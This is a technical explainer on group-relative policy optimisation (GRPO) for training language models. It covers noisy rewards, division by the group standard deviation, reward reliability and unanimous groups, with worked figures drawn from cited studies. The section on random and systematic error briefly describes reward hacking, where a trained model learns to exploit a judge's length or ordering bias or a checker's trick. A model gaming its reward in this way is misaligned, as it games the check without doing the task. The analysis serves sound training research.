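# Unreliable reward signals in group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO)

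## How GRPO turns a group of scores into a training signal

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning method for fine-tuning large language models. For each training prompt, the model writes several answers, and a program or a second model scores them. A training step then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), by Shao, Wang and colleagues, introduced the method in a report on training a 7-billion-parameter model to do mathematics. DeepSeek, the company behind the report, used GRPO again for a general-purpose model, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes. GRPO and its variants have since become a standard choice for training models to reason.

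The scores are rarely exact. A program that compares final answers may reject a correct one because of its formatting, and a model that grades essays may score two equally good essays half a point apart. GRPO's update rule rescales the scores within each group, so every group with unequal scores gets about the same total weight, whether the differences reflect better answers or only scoring noise.

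### Rewards, policy gradients and baselines

Reinforcement learning calls the model in training the policy. Write $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. A policy-gradient method samples an answer and then changes the weights in proportion to

$$\Psi\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

The gradient is the direction in weight space that makes $y$ more likely, and $\Psi$ measures how good $y$ was. The update raises the probability of $y$ when $\Psi$ is positive and lowers it when $\Psi$ is negative. According to Lambert's online textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning*, common algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate $\Psi$ and how they keep the updates stable.

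$\Psi$ is computed from the reward, the number $r$ that a scorer gives to one answer. On tasks with a definite solution, the scorer is usually a checker, which marks an answer right ($r=1$) or wrong ($r=0$), for instance by comparing a final result with a reference or by running tests on code. On open-ended tasks, it is usually a reward model, a model trained on human or AI preferences that scores answers on a continuous scale. The standard training method takes pairs of answers to a prompt $x$ in which annotators preferred one, $y_c$, to the other, $y_r$, and minimises $-\log \mathrm{logistic}(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))$. This loss depends only on the difference between two scores on the same prompt, so adding five points to every score on a prompt would not change it. A reward model trained this way therefore has no meaningful zero, and its scores are safest to read as comparisons between answers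 to one prompt. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, trained with a reward model called Athene-RM-8B for chat prompts and an automatic checker for competition mathematics.

Using the raw reward as $\Psi$ works on average but wastes samples. If a reward model gives every answer to some prompt between 7 and 9, each sampled answer gets a large push upward, and the useful information sits in the small differences between the pushes. The remedy is a baseline, a reference value $b(x)$ that the trainer subtracts from the reward. A baseline that depends only on the prompt leaves the expected update unchanged, since

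$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[b(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=b(x)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b(x)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0,$$

and a well-chosen one makes individual updates much less erratic. What remains after the subtraction, $r-b(x)$, is the simplest form of the advantage: the signed weight with which training makes an answer more or less likely.

### From a learned value model to the group mean

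Before GRPO, reinforcement learning for language models usually used a learned baseline. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that most early work on human feedback used, trains a value model alongside the policy. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that the value model is an additional copy of the language model that predicts, at every token, how much reward is still to come.

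Shao and colleagues replaced the value model for two reasons. It is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds substantially to memory and computation. It is also hard to train, because it has to be accurate at every token while the scorer usually gives a reward only at the last one. They instead sample $G$ answers to the same prompt and use the average of their rewards as the baseline. They add that comparing answers to the same prompt suits reward models, which are trained on such comparisons.

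The argument above requires a baseline that depends only on the prompt, but the group mean also includes the reward of the answer being scored. The leave-one-out baseline, which is the mean of the other $G-1$ rewards, avoids this. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that subtracting the full group mean gives exactly $(G-1)/G$ times the leave-one-out advantage, or seven eighths of it for a group of eight. A slightly higher learning rate makes up for this factor.

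So the group mean is a sound baseline, but it requires sampling several answers per prompt. DeepSeekMath drew 64 answers per question, while the other calculations and experiments in this section mostly use eight. An average of eight rewards is a noisy estimate of how well the model does on a prompt. *Trust the Critic More* (2026) cites several papers that restore a learned value model, including *Bringing value models back*.

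### The advantage and the clipped objective

GRPO goes one step beyond subtracting the mean. For answers $y_1,\dots,y_G$ with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad \mu=\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^G r_j,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^G (r_j-\mu)^2}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. Dividing by $\sigma$ puts rewards from different prompts on the same scale, though some variants of GRPO omit the division. Every token of answer $i$ receives the same $A_i$, so training reinforces a muddled step in a correct solution as much as the step that solved the problem.

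The advantages then enter the objective that training maximises:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^G\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big(\min\big[\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big]-\beta D_{i,t}\Big)\right].$$

The expectation runs over prompts and over groups that the old policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ sampled, that is, the model as it stood when it wrote the answers. $|y_i|$ is the length of answer $i$ in tokens, and $t$ counts through them. The ratio

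$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}$$

compares the probability of token $t$ under the current weights with its probability at sampling time. It lets the trainer take several gradient steps on one batch of answers and still account for how far the model has moved since. At the first step the two models are identical and the ratio is 1.

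Clipping, which GRPO inherits from PPO, limits how far the model moves on a single batch. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, if an answer has a positive advantage and one of its tokens is already more than 1.2 times as likely as it was under the old policy, the clipped term is the smaller one and its gradient is zero. The same happens to a token with a negative advantage once its probability has fallen below 0.8 of the old value. In all other cases the ordinary policy gradient applies, including when the probability has moved the wrong way, for instance when a token in an answer with a positive advantage has become less likely.

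The last term, $\beta D_{i,t}$, penalises drift from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. DeepSeekMath estimates the drift at each token as $D=u-\log u-1$ with $u=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$, which is zero when the two models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise. It sets the penalty's strength, $\beta$, to 0.04. DeepSeek-V3 uses the same formula with one ratio for the whole answer instead of one per token.

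Clipping limits the ratio but leaves the advantage unchanged, so an advantage that came from a scoring mistake enters the first gradient step at full size. DeepSeekMath took only one gradient step per batch of samples, so every ratio was 1 at the update and clipping had no effect.

### What a group of eight contributes

Suppose a model answers a mathematics problem eight times and the checker marks one answer correct. The group mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The correct answer gets the advantage $(1-0.125)/0.331=+2.65$, and each of the seven wrong ones gets $(0-0.125)/0.331=-0.38$. If four answers are correct instead, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct answer gets $+1$ and each wrong one gets $-1$.

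| Correct answers out of 8 | Group mean | Group standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

A rare success thus gets a strong push, and a rare failure an equally strong one in the other direction. It would be a mistake to conclude that the group with one success moves the model most. Bay and Yearick work out the update on the whole prompt for right/wrong rewards. Let $k$ of the $G$ answers be correct, let $s_i=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ be the direction that makes answer $i$ more likely, and let the contrast $C$ be the average of these directions over the correct answers minus their average over the incorrect ones. A correct answer has the advantage $(G-k)/(G\sigma)$ and an incorrect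 one $-k/(G\sigma)$, so

$$\frac1G\sum_i A_i s_i=\frac{k(G-k)}{G^2\sigma}\,C=\sigma C,\qquad\text{with}\quad \sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

The last step uses the fact that $\sigma^2=k(G-k)/G^2$ when rewards are zero or one. The update is the contrast between correct and incorrect answers multiplied by the group standard deviation. Four successes in eight give a multiplier of 0.5. One success in eight gives 0.33, because the correct answer has a large advantage but is the only one.

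This group-standard-deviation identity is exact for any group size and any model, within limits stated in its source paper. The rewards must be binary, and the calculation covers only the first gradient step, before clipping has any effect, and leaves out the drift penalty. DeepSeekMath averages over tokens, but the algebra still holds if $s_i$ stands for the average over an answer's tokens.

If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Strictly, the formula gives $0/0$, but implementations add a small constant to the denominator, which makes the result zero. Such a group, called unanimous, contributes nothing to the reward part of the update, although sampling it takes as much computation as sampling any other group and the drift penalty still applies to its tokens. Unanimous groups are common on very easy and very hard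 prompts.

Reward models almost never produce exact ties. Eight near-identical answers might score between 0.50 and 0.52, and because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, those small differences produce advantages as large as those from a group with widely spread scores.

### Equal weight for unequal evidence

With the formula above, the squared advantages of a group always add up to $G$, unless all its scores are equal. In the examples, $2.65^2+7\times0.38^2$ and $8\times1^2$ both come to 8, up to rounding. Some implementations use $G-1$ instead of $G$ to compute $\sigma$, which makes the total $G-1$; the lone success in eight then gets $+2.47$ and the failures $-0.35$. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove the $G-1$ result in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*. They point out that when the differences inside a group are no larger than the noise in the scores, the advantages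 keep their full size and the noise determines their signs.

The small constant in the denominator helps little. Li, Jiang and colleagues set it to $10^{-4}$, so a group whose rewards have a standard deviation of only 0.01 still keeps 98% of the squared weight it would have without the constant. The extreme case is a group of two, where, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) observes, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards, so a narrow win and a large one produce the same update.

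To say when this is a problem, one needs a measure of how far a group's scores deserve belief. Write each reward as

$$\text{observed reward}=\text{true quality}+\text{error},$$

with an error that is unrelated to the quality. The variance of the rewards within a group is then, in expectation, the variance of true quality plus the variance of the error. Reliability is the share that comes from real differences in quality:

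$$\text{reliability}=\frac{\text{variance of true quality}}{\text{variance of true quality}+\text{error variance}}.$$

It lies between 0, where the scores are pure noise, and 1, where they are exact.

For example, a reward model might score two groups of answers with the same error variance, 0.09. In group A, the answers differ in quality, with a true variance of 0.81, so the reliability is $0.81/0.90=0.9$. In group B, they are nearly equally good, with a true variance of 0.01, so the reliability is $0.01/0.10=0.1$. GRPO divides A's rewards by their standard deviation, about 0.95, and B's by theirs, about 0.32. The advantages in both groups then have unit spread and the same total weight in the batch, but quality accounts for nine tenths of the squared weight in A and only one tenth in B, where the rest is error. GRPO therefore gives every group the same weight, regardless of its reliability.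 The scoring error was the same size in both groups before the division, and is three times as large in B as in A afterwards.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, use the same model of observed rewards to ask how often GRPO pushes an answer in the right direction. For an answer whose true quality lies one standard deviation from the group mean, and for independent, normally distributed errors, the probability of the correct sign is

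$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{SNR}}}{\sqrt{1-1/G}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and SNR is the true variance over the error variance, which is 9 for group A and 1/9 for group B. With eight answers per group the formula gives 99.9% for A and 64% for B, where a coin would get 50%. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for agents, reaches a compatible result from the side of the gradient. It derives a lower bound on the error of GRPO's gradient estimate for a prompt, and the bound grows in inverse proportion to the prompt's reward variance, other things being equal.

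Right/wrong rewards limit the damage from stretching because zeros and ones cannot differ by a tiny amount. In a mixed group of eight, the standard deviation lies between 0.33 and 0.5, so the scaling differs between any two such groups by a factor of about 1.5 at most. With continuous or averaged rewards, the standard deviation has no such minimum. Li, Jiang and colleagues describe a recommendation task in which a suggested title earns the fraction of human respondents who named it. If one list in the group contains a title that one person in 40 named and the other lists contain no title that anyone named, that list gets the same advantage as it would if all 40 had named the title. They call this a worst case. In one of their set-ups, with list length controlled, training on the averaged reward did as well as training on a zero-or-one reward.

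Checkers have a different weakness. Suppose the one "correct" answer in the first row of the table is wrong and the checker passed it by mistake. Its advantage is still $+2.65$, the largest possible in a group of eight. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) gives the general bound as $\sqrt{G-1}$. Even with this bound, an outlier reward can distort training, since the same paper points out that dividing by the standard deviation hides the outlier's size while spreading its effect over the whole group. Take four answers with reward 0 and four with reward 1, and let a scoring fault add 10 points to one of the good ones. That answer's advantage rises from 1 to 2.62. The other three good answers fall from $+1$ to $-0.21$, so training now discourages them.

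A variance of 0.10 in a group's rewards may come entirely from differences in quality or entirely from scoring error, and telling the two apart takes information from outside the group. Scoring the same answer twice can miss most of the error. Zheng and colleagues took 60 travel plans for groups of people with conflicting wishes, made 55 versions of each that changed the presentation but kept the content, and had three language models grade them from 1 to 10. Gemini-3-Flash gave identical scores to identical inputs, but its score for one plan went from 3.5 to 5.5 when only the order in which the plan discussed its travellers changed.

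### Random and systematic error

Scoring errors do different kinds of harm, and the difference decides which remedies can work. Random reward error is unrelated to the content of the answer. It pushes a given kind of answer up in one group and down in another, and over many samples the pushes cancel. Its cost is slower and less steady learning. Systematic reward error favours some kind of answer, for example long ones. It pushes the same way in every group where answers differ in length, and more samples only make the push more consistent. Training then tends towards reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. (An error that all answers to a prompt share is harmless, because it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group mean.)

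*Rate or Fate?* (2026) quantifies this contrast for a checker that passes some fraction of wrong answers and fails some fraction of correct ones. The average gap between the advantages of correct and wrong answers is proportional to one minus the sum of the two error rates. When this quantity is positive, the model still learns to favour correct answers, but the checker's errors slow it down. At zero the signal vanishes, and below zero the model learns to favour wrong answers. The calculation treats all wrong answers as equally likely to pass, so it doesn't cover a checker that is fooled by one particular trick. Such a checker can have a low overall error rate and still train the model to use the trick.

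Random error can become systematic during training. Zheng and colleagues treat the effect of presentation as random, which is reasonable while the model's answers vary in presentation for no particular reason. But if a judge consistently scores one ordering of the same content higher, the model can learn to use that ordering, and the error is then systematic.

Many of the proposed corrections give unreliable groups less weight. Suppose a trainer multiplies all of group B's advantages by 0.1. An answer in B still has a 64% chance of a push in the right direction, because signal and noise shrink together. But the batch improves, because B's contribution to the useful signal falls tenfold while the variance it adds falls a hundredfold, so groups like A dominate the step. Reweighting helps less against systematic errors. If the scorer favours long answers everywhere, lower weights slow the drift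 towards length without changing its direction, and they may not slow it much, because common optimisers such as Adam largely cancel a rescaling that applies equally to all groups. A lower weight limits the harm that either kind of error can do in one step, but it corrects neither, because the rewards inside the group don't change.

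## Deciding whether to divide by the group's standard deviation

GRPO equalises the weight of its groups in a single step, the division by the group standard deviation, and a trainer can leave that step out. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, did so in a variant that they named Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". A compromise keeps a division but uses one standard deviation for the whole batch, meaning all answers to all prompts in one training step. With $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for the group's mean and standard deviation, the options are

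$$A_i^{\text{group}}=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad A_i^{\text{none}}=r_i-\mu,\qquad A_i^{\text{batch}}=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma_{\text{batch}}}.$$

Within a group, the three sets of advantages are proportional, and all three are zero in unanimous groups. The choice affects only how much groups count relative to one another and how large the updates are overall.

Batch scaling gives groups the same relative weights as no division, because every advantage in the step shares the factor $1/\sigma_{\text{batch}}$. *SeeUPO* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, proves that a shared factor leaves the solution of its update problem unchanged, whereas a factor that varies between prompts breaks a condition of its convergence guarantee. Unlike no division, batch scaling also makes the advantages independent of the reward's units. If a trainer switches to a reward model whose scores are ten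 times as large, batch-scaled advantages stay the same, but undivided advantages grow tenfold. Adam cancels most of that growth, but the reward now counts ten times as much against the drift penalty.

Some versions of batch scaling also replace the group mean with the mean of the whole batch, as *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) does in its formula. This is risky with a reward model, whose scores have no meaningful zero. If it happens to score every answer to a prompt highly, training makes all of them more likely, including the bad ones. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a safer version from REINFORCE++, which subtracts the group mean and then normalises over the batch.

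Dr. GRPO removes both the division by the standard deviation and the factor $1/|y_i|$ from the objective. The latter factor makes the penalty per token smaller the longer a wrong answer is. Liu and colleagues report that Dr. GRPO stops wrong answers from growing ever longer, an effect one would expect from removing the length factor and not from removing the division. Comparing GRPO with the full Dr. GRPO therefore reveals little about the effect of the division. The experiments below vary only the division.

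### Right/wrong rewards

For rewards of zero and one, leaving out the division changes the multiplier on the contrast between correct and incorrect answers from $\sigma$ to $\sigma^2$, as Bay and Yearick point out. For groups of eight this gives:

| Correct answers out of 8 | Factor $1/\sigma$ | Update with division ($\sigma$) | Update without division ($\sigma^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | 3.02 | 0.331 | 0.109 |
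| 2 or 6 | 2.31 | 0.433 | 0.188 |
| 3 or 5 | 2.07 | 0.484 | 0.234 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

A group split evenly between successes and failures gets the largest update with or without division by the standard deviation, but the division reduces the differences between groups. In groups of eight, a group with one success gets 66% of the evenly split group's update under GRPO and 44% without the division. Among groups of even size $G$ that contain both successes and failures, the largest factor $1/\sigma$ is $G/(2\sqrt{G-1})$ times the smallest. This ratio grows with group size, from 1.51 for eight answers to 2.07 for 16 and 4.03 for the 64 that DeepSeekMath sampled.

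Liu and colleagues call the extra weight on nearly unanimous groups a "question-level difficulty bias". Whether it is a defect depends on the goal of training. Bay and Yearick restate a known result for very large groups: training without the division optimises the average success rate $p$, while GRPO optimises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, whose slope is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The slope is 4.6 at a success rate of 5% and 2 at 50%, so GRPO gives a small improvement on the harder prompt more than twice as much weight. That may suit someone who wants the model to make headway on problems it almost always fails, but someone who wants the highest average accuracy has no reason to want it.

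Dividing by the standard deviation shifts the update toward very easy and very hard problems, but only mildly when groups are small. Bay and Yearick used 215,608 mathematics problems from the Big-Math collection, along with Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on each over 64 attempts, to calculate how much of the total update would go to problems with a success rate below 10% or above 90%. For very large groups, the share is 13.9% without the division and 24.7% with it. In their simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 14.3% and 17.0%. The difference is smaller because many groups of eight on such problems are all correct or all wrong, and so contribute nothing to the update.

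That simulation gave each of 6,000 artificial prompts its own success rate, with starting values from Big-Math, and trained for 150 steps. The hardest quarter of the prompts reached a mean success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without. Some of this gap may come from faster learning, since $\sigma$ is at most 0.5 for right/wrong rewards and dividing by it at least doubles every update. A higher learning rate would do the same without the division. The simulated prompts also share no parameters and have a perfect checker, so putting extra weight on hard prompts can't do any harm in this set-up.

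A checker can mark a wrong answer as correct. If the model cannot solve a prompt at all, every success in the group is such a mistake, and if the checker's error rate is low, a group with any successes will usually have only one. For a group of eight answers with one success, dividing by the standard deviation raises the group's weight relative to an evenly split group to about one and a half times what it would be without the division.

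### Continuous rewards

With continuous rewards, the factor $1/\sigma$ can be almost arbitrarily large. Two groups with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.002, for example, get factors of 5 and 500. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO with PPO on two simulated control tasks, a pendulum and a running robot. They focused on the version without division for these tasks because the standard deviations of continuous rewards can differ by orders of magnitude between groups. The simulator computes these rewards exactly, so even small differences between them are real. But if every attempt from some starting position earns nearly the same reward, those differences are hardly worth learning from, and the division still magnifies them. Wei and colleagues kept the division for their language-model experiments, which included mathematics with right/wrong rewards.

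Scoring error makes this problem worse. In the earlier example of groups A and B, with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, scoring error makes up half of the squared weight that GRPO gives the two groups together. Without the division, the error's share falls to 18%, because A's raw spread is 0.95 and B's is 0.32, which makes A's advantages three times as large as B's. Batch scaling also gives 18%. However, A is nine times as reliable as B, so both methods still give B too much weight relative to its reliability. Multiplying each group's GRPO advantages by its reliability would reduce the error's share to 11%.

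There is a further problem. The raw spread puts A and B in the right order only because their error variances are equal. Two more groups show what can happen when they are not:

| Group | Variance of true quality | Error variance | Spread of the rewards | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.1 |

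Dropping the division stops GRPO from magnifying small differences between nearly tied rewards, but it doesn't make the weights reflect how reliable the rewards are. Without the division, D gets as much weight as A even though D is mostly noise, and C gets as little as B even though C is mostly signal.

Li, Zhang and colleagues use the same split of a reward into true quality and error to argue that dividing by the standard deviation helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and tightly clustered. In their chat experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using GRPO with and without the division, on 10,000 real user prompts with eight answers per prompt. The reward model Athene-RM-8B scored the answers during training, and GPT-4o judged the results. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4-turbo, the length-corrected win rate rose from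 48.74% to 52.57% when they dropped the division. On the creative-writing prompts of Arena-Hard, another comparison benchmark, it rose from 61.1% to 68.1%.

They repeated the comparison with two rewards that also favoured diversity. When the reward favoured unusual word sequences, dropping the division raised scores by similar amounts, 5.3 points on AlpacaEval and 6.6 on Arena-Hard. When it favoured distinct content, dropping the division raised the AlpacaEval score by 3.5 points, but the Arena-Hard score fell from 69.7% to 68.8%, well within its margin of error.

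On mathematics, the division made almost no difference to average accuracy. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 10,000 problems with an automatic checker. Average accuracy over four competition benchmarks was 23.40% with the division and 23.50% without it, and the chance of at least one correct answer in 128 attempts was 53.42% with it and 53.37% without. Individual benchmarks changed more; accuracy rose by 1.6 points on AIME and fell by 0.9 on OlympiadBench. *Magistral* (2025), a report by the company Mistral AI, compared all three options in its own training and also found no significant difference in evaluation scores or in the growth of answer length. Its team chose to scale over a minibatch, citing the difficulty bias.

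The chat result is good evidence against the division with that reward model, but weaker evidence that noise was the reason. The chat and mathematics runs differ in model, task, drift penalty and type of reward, and nobody measured the error variance of Athene-RM-8B in either. With eight right/wrong rewards, the division can't do much because its factor is bounded, and that alone could explain the null result on mathematics, whether or not the checker is accurate. In the chat run, dropping the division also changed the balance between the reward and the drift penalty. Batch scaling could have held that balance steadier. The tables don't show the spread over repeated training runs. A cleaner test would add known amounts of noise to exact continuous rewards and find the level at which the division starts to hurt.

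### The case for dividing

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defends the division as a way of choosing the step size. A standard rule in optimisation makes the step inversely proportional to the curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Where the gradient changes quickly, a long step overshoots. For a single prompt with right/wrong rewards, the objective is the success rate $p$, which follows an S-shaped curve as the model improves. The curve is nearly flat close to 0 and 1, so longer steps are safe there.

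They make this precise for a simplified model whose answer scores depend linearly on its weights. The curvature at the current weights is at most $4X^2p(1-p)$, where $X$ is a limit on the size of the model's input features. Since $p(1-p)$ is the variance of the reward, this seems to call for dividing by the variance and not by its square root. But a step has to be safe along its whole length, and $p$ changes on the way. Within a distance of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}/X$, the curvature is at most

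$$\tfrac52\,X^2\sqrt{p(1-p)},$$

which is proportional to the standard deviation. Matching the step to this bound gives GRPO's rule.

GRPO's convergence bound therefore equals the bound for undivided training times a multiplier, which is $\tfrac52$ times the average standard deviation over prompts and steps. GRPO has the better bound when that average is below 0.4, and the average cannot exceed 0.5. In training runs on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the multiplier ended at 0.28 on the easier problems and 0.45 on the harder ones. But a better bound need not mean faster training. The multiplier was already below 1 during the first 100 steps, when all the methods performed alike.

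The proof needs several conditions that real training doesn't meet: exact gradients, known standard deviations, one correct answer per prompt, and no interference, meaning that an update on one prompt leaves the others unchanged. Ge and colleagues found that gradients from different prompts were nearly orthogonal at the start of training, as the last condition requires, but became more coupled later. They also found that a rough estimate of a prompt's curvature had a correlation of 0.41 with its reward variance when they measured both at the same point in training, but no correlation when they measured them at different points.

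They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model on GSM8K with eight answers per prompt, three random seeds and the same group-mean baseline throughout. Final accuracy, with the standard deviation across seeds, was:

| Scaling | GSM8K, easier | GSM8K, harder | MATH level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group standard deviation | 97.2 ± 0.4 | 87.1 ± 1.2 | 58.3 ± 0.9 |
| Batch standard deviation | 96.1 ± 0.5 | 85.3 ± 1.3 | 55.7 ± 1.1 |
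| No division | 95.1 ± 0.6 | 84.2 ± 1.5 | 54.1 ± 1.3 |

The comparison is fair to the undivided rule, since every method ran at the learning rate that worked best for that rule. But only part of GRPO's lead can come from reweighting prompts. Batch scaling and no division weight the prompts within a step the same way, but their scores differ by 1.0 to 1.6 points. Ge and colleagues note that Adam doesn't fully cancel a factor that changes between steps, so batch scaling may act partly as a learning-rate schedule. Reweighting accounts for the gap of 1.1 to 2.6 points between the first two rows. On the harder GSM8K problems, that gap is less than two standard errors with three seeds.

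The lead also depends on the stage of training. It appeared between steps 100 and 300, once success rates differed more between prompts, and reached about 7 points over training without division on the harder problems before narrowing. The lead did not appear with a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve 68% of its training problems. Late in training, its accuracy was 85.9% with the group's standard deviation, 85.4% with the batch's and 86.1% with no division, each with a seed-to-seed deviation of 0.6. Few problems still produced groups with both right and wrong answers, and those problems had similar success rates, so the division barely changed their relative weights. When the same model was trained on a harder set, dividing by the group's standard deviation led batch scaling by about 2 points and no division by 6 on held-out AMC competition problems, but each method was run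 only once. The 2025 abstract of *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* claimed consistent gains, but the later version limits the claim to training on prompts with varied success rates.

Ge and colleagues also propose keeping the division but changing which prompts enter the batch. If the trainer draws each prompt with probability proportional to its standard deviation and then divides by that standard deviation, the two factors cancel on average, and the expected update points towards a higher average success rate, as it does in undivided training. The proof for this version doesn't rely on the no-interference condition. In the 7-billion-parameter run, this version reached 87.1%, one point above undivided training, mainly because it stopped generating samples for prompts that the model already solved every time.

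### When each side is right

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because they consider different risks. The curvature argument relies on exact gradients and rewards, so overshooting is the only risk. A small standard deviation then means that the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong on the prompt, and a longer step is safe. With a noisy scorer, a small standard deviation can mean that the answers are about equally good and the scores differ by chance. A longer step then moves the model further in a mostly random direction, even where the curve is flat. Ge and colleagues leave training with learned reward models to future work.

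Dividing by the group's standard deviation is a sensible default when the checker is accurate, groups have 8 or 16 responses, and many prompts of varied difficulty are still unsolved. It may gain a few points, and no test above shows it doing harm. Once most prompts are solved, the choice makes no difference. The case for leaving the division out is stronger when the aim is plain average accuracy, when groups are much larger, or when the checker tends to pass wrong answers on hard prompts.

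With a reward model or averaged grades, the better default is to subtract the group mean and divide by the batch's standard deviation. The evidence is indirect because the chat experiment tested removing the division, not batch scaling. However, both methods give prompts the same relative weights within a step, and batch scaling also keeps the reward in proportion to the drift penalty. Dividing by the group's own standard deviation is better when a reward model uses a narrow range of scores on some kinds of prompt and a wide range on others but is equally reliable on both, as with groups C and A. In that case, the division corrects a real distortion, and without it the prompts with the narrow range would have too little influence on training.

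## Adjusting for prompts that are very hard or very easy

A group whose answers all get the same reward adds nothing to the reward part of the update, whether or not the trainer divides by the standard deviation. Such groups occur even with a perfect checker, because a small sample of answers to a hard prompt often contains no correct ones. Several papers conclude that GRPO neglects hard prompts and propose giving them more weight. Their arguments are mostly about how much the model can learn from a group, not how reliable its scores are.

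### How often groups are unanimous

If the model answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, and its $G$ answers are independent, the chance that they are all right or all wrong is

$$p^G+(1-p)^G.$$

| Success rate | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% or 95% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 20% or 80% | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |
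| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The share of samples with zero advantage changes as the model learns. In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with right/wrong rewards, and this share rose from about 40% to 69%. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, peaked at 46.3% at step 750 and fell to 43.0% by step 1,090. The paper attributes the fall to the loss of signal. The timing is consistent with that, though missing signal explains a plateau better than a decline.

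The simplest response is to discard unanimous groups and sample replacements. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that Yu, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps drawing prompts until it has a full batch of mixed groups, meaning groups with both right and wrong answers. This keeps the number of useful groups per step constant but requires generating more answers. At a success rate of 10%, a trainer has to sample 1.8 groups of eight on average for every mixed one. At 1%, it has to sample 13 groups, or just over 100 answers. If 69% of groups are unanimous, as they were late in Tan and colleagues' run, the average is 3.2 groups.

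Choosing prompts in advance avoids much of this waste. If a trainer keeps only prompts with success rates between 0.2 and 0.8, at most 17% of groups of eight will be unanimous. But the trainer has to estimate those success rates first, and the estimates go out of date as the model improves. This range also excludes the hardest problems, which may be the ones the trainer cares about.

### Whether GRPO gives rare successes too little credit

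Discarding unanimous groups, or simply getting no signal from them, leaves the mixed ones. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, point out that the mixed groups are not a fair sample. Take one prompt with success rate $p$. Over all groups, the mean reward averages $p$. Restricting the average to mixed groups removes the all-wrong groups, whose mean is zero, and the all-correct groups, which contributed $p^G$. Dividing what is left by the probability of a mixed group gives

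$$\mathbb{E}[\mu\mid\text{mixed}]=\frac{p-p^G}{1-p^G-(1-p)^G}.$$

With $p=0.1$ and eight answers, the baseline averages 0.176 in mixed groups, the ones that drive learning, which is 0.076 too high. The error is symmetric around a success rate of one half, so at $p=0.9$ the baseline is on average 0.076 too low. A mixed group of eight has a mean between 0.125 and 0.875, so its baseline is always too high if the prompt's success rate is below that range and always too low if it is above. Yang and colleagues conclude that correct answers to hard prompts receive too little credit, and wrong answers to easy prompts too small a penalty.

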